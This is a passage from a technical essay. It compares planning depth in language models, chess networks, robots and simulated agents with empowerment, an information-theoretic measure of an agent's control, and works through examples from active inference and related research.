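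Chen and colleagues then tested whether the deeper parts of the trees affected the moves. They compared two statistical models of the choices. The first passed values back from the ends of the tree, as a planner would, and the second scored only the position right after each candidate move. The second model predicted the moves better for every language model they fitted. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found that the first kind of model predicted people's moves better.

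An experiment on three of the language models supported this result. When Chen and colleagues deleted all the reasoning about the chosen move and asked for a new answer, the models changed their move in 32% to 60% of turns. When the researchers restored only the passages about the move and its immediate consequences, the rate fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Also restoring the deeper passages lowered it by at most about two percentage points. A model can therefore write out a tree four plies deep and still choose a move based almost entirely on the first ply.

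The short-sighted statistical model's choices still take the future into account, since it gives points for three in a row, which matters only because it can become four in a row. A good way of scoring positions can replace some look-ahead, as the simulated rat's preferences did on the eight-by-eight grid.

### Look-ahead without written steps

A language model might also plan without writing anything down. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each one in a single forward pass through the network's layers. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps of a path a model can work out within one pass.

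The researchers used star-shaped graphs, with several branches of equal length leading from the centre. The model receives the graph's connections and the node at the end of one branch, and must output the first node on that branch. The branches look alike from the centre, so a model can beat chance only by connecting the two ends of the branch. The researchers trained each model on a single branch length and gave it feedback only on whether its final answer was right.

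Small networks trained from scratch managed three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after further training. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not train, reached seven with examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. Each figure is the greatest number of steps at which a model did detectably better than chance, so the model may not have been reliable at that number.

The limits depended heavily on training. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step problems, but models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small networks handled at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long problems. The limits therefore reflect what a network learns from this kind of training more than what it could compute. When allowed to write out their steps, the models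 solved 20-step problems, the longest in the study.

In the small networks, attention patterns between parts of the input suggested that the successful networks traced the path backward from the target. If so, the number of steps measures distance to a goal, as in inductive planning, rather than planning depth.

Other researchers look for signs of a plan in a model's internal activity. A common tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict something, such as a future word, from that activity. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a language model's final answer while it was still writing out its reasoning. In one task, the model had to determine whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list. The probes did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, and then their accuracy rose above 90%. On easier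 questions, they sometimes predicted a rough answer near the start of the reasoning.

These results show when the answer becomes available, not whether the model has a plan. A person counting the same digits aloud wouldn't know the answer until the end either, but would know from the start that they planned to count them all.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They define a model as planning a word if an internal representation of that word causes the model to produce it later and also shapes the text leading up to it. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability grew with size. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

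Requiring the representation to have effects is important because a probe can succeed without finding anything the model uses. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) warns that a flexible enough probe can score well by memorising the right answers. The paper combines probes with activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a network's activity with activity from a different input and see whether the output changes.

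### Chess networks and robots

The neural network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero can choose a move without searching through continuations. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used probes and patching to find out whether the network still looks ahead internally. He tested it on puzzles with one winning first move and a known best continuation.

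Jenner and colleagues had earlier found signs of look-ahead to the third move, counting both players' moves. Cruz's probes could predict where pieces would land as far ahead as the seventh move. Their accuracy at that distance was low, but higher than that of the same probes on a network with random weights.

For the patching experiments, Cruz altered each position slightly so that the winning move no longer worked, then copied the network's activity at one square from the altered position into the original. Copying the activity at the square where the fifth move would land made the network less likely to choose the correct first move in most types of puzzle, but the effect was strong in some and barely visible in others. Patching the squares of the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect, although the probes could partly predict them. Seven moves is therefore the greatest distance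 at which Cruz detected information about future moves in selected puzzles, not a depth to which the network evaluates every position.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a 2025 paper on the same chess program, reports that learned priors can override the network's look-ahead in the choice of move. When this happens, an observer who saw only the move would underestimate how far ahead the network had computed.

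Plans can also form in a network that nobody designed to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares. According to the summary in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), the agent's internal activity encodes the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle.

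Robots that plan with a learned model of the world allow a more direct experiment, because the designer sets how many steps the robot predicts before it acts. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that with five-step predictions, such models guided a robot reliably only when its target was five to ten control steps away, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Making the model's prediction component 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not extend this range.

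To separate the effect of short plans from the effect of wrong predictions, the researchers replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, whose predictions are exact. The planner, still looking five steps ahead, succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away but only 41% when it was 20 steps away. The robots could complete long tasks well if someone gave them intermediate targets within the predicted steps. A robot's success at a 50-step task may therefore depend on a person having already divided the task into short stretches.

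## How planning depth relates to the horizon of empowerment

An agent can evaluate many future steps without being able to change what happens at any of them, so planning depth does not measure control. Empowerment measures control as the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. It also has a time horizon, the number of steps $n$ over which it is calculated, which is easy to confuse with planning depth.

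### Control measured in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treat an agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing a sequence of $n$ actions, and it receives the message as whatever its sensor registers after the last action. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

Here $A^n$ is the sequence of actions starting at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading $n$ steps later. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the reading. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose among the sequences, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it usually does.

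Suppose an agent on an endless line can sense its position, and at each step it can move left, move right or stay. Every sequence of actions has one certain result. In such cases, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a review of the field, explain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of sensor readings the agent can bring about. After $n$ steps the agent can be anywhere from $n$ places to the left to $n$ places to the right, so

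$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \log_2(2n+1)$$

Empowerment is 1.58 bits for one step and 2.81 bits for three. With three steps, the agent has 27 action sequences but can reach only seven places, and sequences that end in the same place count as one option. Empowerment grows slowly with the horizon. It is 7.65 bits at 100 steps, and each further doubling of the horizon adds about one bit.

Unreliable actions and coarse sensors both lower empowerment. A switch that always turns a lamp on or off as intended gives 1 bit, but one that does the opposite 10% of the time gives 0.53 bits. If the agent on the line could sense only whether it was left of, right of or exactly at its starting point, its empowerment would be 1.58 bits at every horizon.

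Control that the agent can't perceive doesn't add to its empowerment. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put an agent on an endless grid, where it could move to any of the four neighbouring squares or stay. Its 5-step empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. They then added a box that the agent could push. If the agent could sense the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box. If it couldn't, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits, although the agent could move the box just as easily.

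### What a longer horizon changes

An agent in the middle of a locked three-by-three room has the same 1-step empowerment as an agent on the open grid, because both can reach five squares (2.32 bits). Over five steps, the agent in the room can reach only its nine squares (3.17 bits), while the agent outside can reach 61 (5.93 bits). An agent that maximised 1-step empowerment would have no reason to leave the room. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that short-term and long-term empowerment usually favour different actions.

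A longer horizon isn't always more useful, however. Klyubin and colleagues also calculated empowerment in a maze of 100 squares. Over ten steps, it ranged from 4.50 bits (about 23 reachable squares) in the most confined square to 6.41 bits (about 85) in the best connected. If the horizon were long enough for the agent to get from any square to any other, empowerment would be $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, everywhere, and an agent that wanted only empowerment would have no reason to prefer one square to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An agent that prefers one particular square still has a reason to go there, however far ahead it plans.

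Empowerment over a short horizon can also reflect the structure of the world beyond that horizon. In the maze, squares with high 10-step empowerment tended to have a shorter average distance to all other squares, including those more than ten steps away. Salge and colleagues warn that this depends on the world being much the same throughout. On the grid with the box, for example, an agent more than $n$ steps from the box has the same $n$-step empowerment as it would without the box.

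As with planning, the number of action sequences grows exponentially with $n$. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut in which the agent keeps only the few sequences that contribute most to its empowerment, then extends them from where they end. Like pruning in planning, this trades some accuracy for a longer horizon.

### Empowerment and expected free energy

Expected free energy and empowerment both depend on what would follow from an agent's actions, but they score different things.

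| | Expected free energy | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| What receives the score | One policy | A situation, considering all action sequences together |
| Preferences | Included | None |
| Uncertainty | Ambiguity makes a policy worse, and expected learning makes it better | Unpredictable results of actions lower it |
| Observations that count | Those at every step up to the planning depth | Usually only the one at step $n$ |
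| Who chooses the horizon | The modeller, as part of the agent's design | Whoever does the calculation |

The earlier choice between a snack at the first step and a meal at the third shows the effect of counting only the last observation. Suppose the agent senses only food and can take either path. Its empowerment is 1 bit at $n = 1$, because it can get a snack or nothing. At $n = 2$ both paths bring nothing, so its empowerment is zero. At $n = 3$ it is 1 bit again. An agent that plans two steps ahead still counts the snack, because expected free energy adds up the steps. Empowerment also doesn't depend on preferences, so it would be the same if the agent detested meals.

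Klyubin and colleagues allow other choices of observation, including the whole sequence of sensor readings. In their example, a page looks the same after being turned with either hand, but the reader feels which hand moved. If the agent on the line counted every reading, it could tell all 27 three-step sequences apart, and its empowerment would be 4.75 bits instead of 2.81.

Kiefer (2025) explains in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* that, without preferences, minimising expected free energy amounts to maximising information gain about hidden states. This differs from empowerment, which is information that passes from actions to observations, and an agent can have either without the other. An agent that knows its position on the line has nothing to learn, so every policy has an epistemic value of zero, but it still has 2.81 bits of empowerment over three steps. Someone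 who will hear the result of a coin toss whatever they do can expect to gain one bit of information, but they have no empowerment over what they hear.

The simplest versions of both frameworks use action sequences fixed in advance. Salge and colleagues cite work by Capdepuy showing that an agent's empowerment can increase if its later actions may depend on what it observes along the way. Sophisticated inference adds the same freedom to planning.

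*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) allows actions to depend on the current state and measures how much the agent can influence its state at a random future time instead of at a fixed horizon. That time is nine steps away on average if the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and 99 steps away if $\gamma$ is 0.99.

Their results also bear on whether an agent without a goal should seek empowerment in case it acquires one later. They prove that, in environments with finitely many states, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown reward if all kinds of reward are equally likely. If some rewards are likelier than others, or if states vary continuously, a highly empowered agent may barely be able to adapt.

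Klyubin and colleagues point out that a researcher can calculate $n$-step empowerment from outside the agent, for instance to select which simulated organisms reproduce. The organisms would then evolve to behave as if they were maximising their empowerment, without calculating it or planning. An empowerment horizon of ten steps is therefore no evidence that the agent plans ten steps ahead.

### What an agent can do and what it believes it can do

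Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Polani and Friston, distinguish several kinds of empowerment in *Active Inference* (2026). Objective empowerment uses the true probabilities of observations given the agent's actions. Subjective empowerment uses the agent's beliefs about those probabilities, so it measures how much control the agent thinks it has.

They also distinguish potential empowerment, which assumes the agent is free to choose any action, from actual empowerment, which accounts for the agent's goals. In an example they borrow from Polani, a football player with the ball could send it almost anywhere, so the player's potential empowerment is high. In front of an open goal, the player's wish to score leaves only one option, so their actual empowerment is much smaller.

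Wilson and colleagues calculated subjective potential empowerment in a simplified version of the T-shaped maze, with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit the cue. Once it enters an arm, it cannot leave and keeps observing whatever it found there. The agent plans only one step ahead, and Wilson and colleagues also calculated its empowerment over one step.

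At the start, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. It has three actions, but going left and going right each give it an even chance of cheese or a shock. It can't use the choice between them to control what it observes, so they count as one option and visiting the cue counts as another. In either arm, its empowerment is zero, because every action leads to the same observation. After visiting the cue, its empowerment is 1.58 bits, or $\log_2 3$, because it now expects cheese from one arm, a shock from the other and the same signal again if it returns to the cue.

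An active inference agent visits the cue for its epistemic value, and doing so raises the agent's empowerment to the maximum for three actions. Wilson and colleagues conclude that modellers don't need to add empowerment as a separate objective. The agent's planning depth stays at one while its empowerment varies from 0 to 1.58 bits.

Visiting the cue can be read as raising only the agent's subjective empowerment, because the agent learned more about the control it had without gaining any more. Wilson and colleagues treat the agent's subjective and objective empowerment as equal because they gave it the true transition probabilities. But those probabilities average over the two places where the cheese might be, and in any single run the cheese is already in one arm. An observer who knew which one would calculate 1.58 bits from the start, because the three actions would already have three different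 results. Salge and colleagues give a general inequality of this kind, in which average empowerment is at least as high when the calculation uses the state of the world as when it ignores it.

The 1-bit figure also depends on what the agent can observe. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position, so there are 24 possible observations. Wilson and colleagues note that every action then leads to different observations, so empowerment is already at its maximum at the start.

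The more general hypothesis that exploring increases empowerment has exceptions. For example, an agent that enters a room to find out what is inside would lose most of its options if the door locked behind it.

Actual empowerment would be an even worse guide to planning. Wilson and colleagues note that an agent that loves cheese would have an actual empowerment of zero, because it would always visit the cue and then go to the cheese. The measure would therefore give a perfect planner with a definite goal the same score as a trapped agent.

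### Why a model's reach limits only subjective empowerment

Wilson and colleagues' definitions imply a relation between both kinds of empowerment and how far ahead the agent's model extends, though Wilson and colleagues don't state one. Let $p(o_{t+n} \mid a^n)$ be the true probability of an observation after a sequence of $n$ actions, and let $q(o_{t+n} \mid a^n)$ be its probability under the agent's model. Objective empowerment is the channel capacity calculated from $p$, and subjective empowerment is the channel capacity calculated from $q$.

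Suppose the model makes predictions at most $M$ steps ahead. If $n$ is at most $M$, the agent can calculate its subjective empowerment. If $n$ is greater than $M$, the model does not distinguish between the effects of different action sequences at step $n$. As far as the agent can tell, its actions carry no information that far, so its subjective empowerment is zero. Changing $M$ changes $q$ but not the agent's objective empowerment, because $p$ depends on the environment and on the agent's sensors and means of acting.

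For example, an agent on the endless line with a one-step model has a subjective empowerment of 1.58 bits at $n = 1$ and zero at $n = 3$. Its objective empowerment at $n = 3$ is 2.81 bits, the same as that of an agent that could predict a thousand steps ahead.

If an agent's model extends exactly as far as its planning, $M$ equals its planning depth, which therefore determines its reach. Many agents could run their models further than they do when they plan. The simulated agent in Wilson's maze, for instance, could keep applying its transition probabilities past its planning depth. For such an agent, planning depth limits the empowerment it considers when it acts, but not the empowerment it could calculate.

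Greater reach allows an agent to have subjective empowerment at longer horizons, but doesn't guarantee it. Subjective empowerment can also exceed objective empowerment. For example, a passenger who wrongly believes that a disconnected button closes the lift doors has 1 bit of subjective empowerment over the doors but no objective empowerment.

Objective empowerment and planning depth can come apart completely. Suppose a small child presses either a red button or a blue one, and ten years later a lamp in her room lights up in that colour. She presses at random and predicts nothing, so her planning depth is zero. If a step lasts a year, her objective empowerment over the lamp at $n = 10$ is 1 bit, while her subjective empowerment is zero. (If she moved house and never saw the lamp, her objective empowerment over it would be zero too, because only perceived effects count.)

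A prisoner serving a long sentence might think through the next ten years day by day before he acts. The guards decide where he goes, what he eats and whom he sees, and he controls only whether the light in his cell is on. His planning depth is about 3,650 days, but if his model is accurate, planning that far ahead only shows him how little he can change. His empowerment is 1 bit, whether he calculates it for tomorrow or for the last day of the ten years.

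Planning can increase an agent's objective empowerment by leading it to a better situation, but it can't change the objective empowerment of the situation the agent is already in. If a prisoner could escape through some sequence of actions, that sequence counts towards his objective empowerment whether or not he has thought of it. Discovering it would raise his subjective empowerment, but his objective empowerment would rise only once he was outside and had more options.

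Objective empowerment is closer to the physical light cone than to the care light cone, because it concerns what an agent can affect and leaves out what the agent cares about.

### Three objectives in one small world

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, September 2026) compared agents with three objectives in the same simulated world. One agent minimised expected free energy and another maximised empowerment. The third followed the maximum occupancy principle, which proposes that agents try to keep their future paths through actions and states as varied as possible. In these simulations, its objective counted only the variety of its actions.

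The world was a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each step used one unit of energy, and a meal gave the agent 15, up to a maximum of 30. The sources ran out and refilled at random, and the agent could tell whether a source had food only by standing on it. An agent with no energy died. The active inference agent preferred all living states equally and gave death a low probability. The maximum occupancy agent had no such preference, but it avoided death because a dead agent has only one action left.

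The maximum occupancy agent kept travelling between the two sources. The active inference agent settled near one of them, where it could both eat and check whether there was food. The empowerment agent also stayed near one source. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that empowerment behaves much like active inference.

The agents had very different horizons, however. The active inference and maximum occupancy agents both used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote limited the empowerment agent to five steps. They could calculate the other two objectives recursively, computing each state's value from the values of the states that follow it. Empowerment has no such recursion, so they had to go through every action sequence separately for each state. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly 10 million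 sequences of ten steps.

The two food sources are eight moves apart, too far for the empowerment agent's calculation at one source to include reaching the other. It may therefore have stayed put because of its objective or because of its short horizon. The active inference agent stayed put even with a long horizon, which shows that a short one isn't necessary for this behaviour, but not what an empowerment agent with a longer horizon would do. One way to find out would be to put the two sources within five moves of each other.

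The comparison between active inference and maximum occupancy is fairer because those agents had the same discount factor, and it shows that two agents with the same effective horizon can behave quite differently. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote varied how closely the active inference agent's choices followed its scores. When its choices were most random, it explored most of the grid but survived for only 539 steps on average. When it followed its scores closely, it survived for 4,883 steps and spent nearly all its time at one source. At an intermediate setting, it survived about as long as the maximum occupancy agent but made 3.8 trips between the sources per thousand steps, while the maximum occupancy agent made 13.3.

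Some of that difference depends on how heavily the active inference agent is penalized for dying. The preference Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave it implies a penalty of about 1,382, but they used 100 because the higher figure made the agent extremely cautious. This choice hardly matters when the agent follows its scores closely, but it matters when the agent's choices are more random.

### One generative model for both objectives

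An experimenter could separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the horizon by giving agents the same model and changing only what they try to achieve. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) shows how to do this by separating three parts of active inference that are usually presented as one: predicting the consequences of each sequence of actions, scoring those predictions and choosing a sequence.

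Biehl and colleagues show that empowerment or other objectives, such as seeking knowledge, can replace expected free energy as the scoring function without changing the inference or the method of choosing actions. In his shorter account, Biehl calls the scoring function a motivation functional.

Suppose an agent has to choose between a closet that contains a meal but will lock once the agent enters, and an open field with no food. Expected free energy favours the closet if the agent prefers meals, whereas empowerment favours the field. The agent can have the same beliefs and look equally far ahead under both objectives, so the objective alone can explain the different choices. An observer who didn't know the objective might see the agent choose the field and conclude that it was planning for later meals.

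An agent that seeks empowerment has to specify two horizons, even if they share a model. Empowerment is a property of a situation, so the agent has to predict which situations it could reach and then how much control it would have in each. If it looks $h$ steps ahead for a situation with high $n$-step empowerment, its model has to cover $h + n$ steps. For example, an agent that chooses its next move by the 5-step empowerment of the square it will reach looks six steps ahead, although it compares situations only one step away. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) separates these horizons formally, keeping $n$ fixed while changing the number of steps over which the agent adds up the empowerment of the situations it visits.

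Biehl and colleagues treat the objectives as alternatives. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, proposes adding them together. He writes that agency arises in a system that minimises

$$A = \alpha L_{\text{curiosity}} + \beta L_{\text{empowerment}} + \gamma L_{\text{mesa}}$$

The curiosity term measures how badly the agent predicts events, and the empowerment term is the channel capacity $\mathfrak{E}_n$. The last term represents the goals of any separate optimiser that has developed inside the system, a concern in AI safety.

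The formula has the wrong sign. The agent is supposed to maximise empowerment, but a system that minimised $A$ with a positive $\beta$ would try to lose control over its future. Kapelko also describes curiosity as seeking prediction errors, but minimising the curiosity term would reward a system for staying where it already predicts well. He reports no experiment with the combined objective. Wilson and colleagues' agent increased its empowerment in a T-shaped maze without an empowerment term, which suggests that such a term may sometimes be redundant.

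A version with the sign corrected might be useful for an agent weighing a present goal against keeping its options open. It would need a rule for choosing both $n$ and the weights. In the closet and field example, suppose the agent has the preferences from the snack example, 0.7 for a meal and 0.1 for nothing. It looks one step ahead and adds $\beta$ times the empowerment of the place it will reach, with its position as the only observation. The meal makes the closet better by $\ln 7$, or about 1.95. The closet is a single square, so its empowerment is zero.

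| Empowerment horizon | Empowerment in the field | Value added to the field if $\beta = 0.5$ | Favoured option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 bits | 1.16 | Closet |
| 5 | 5.93 bits | 2.97 | Field |

The agent changes its choice although its preferences and the weight $\beta$ stay the same. In a bounded world, a longer horizon can also stop the empowerment term from affecting where the agent goes. If the field were a walled maze of 100 squares, a long enough horizon would make every square equally empowered.
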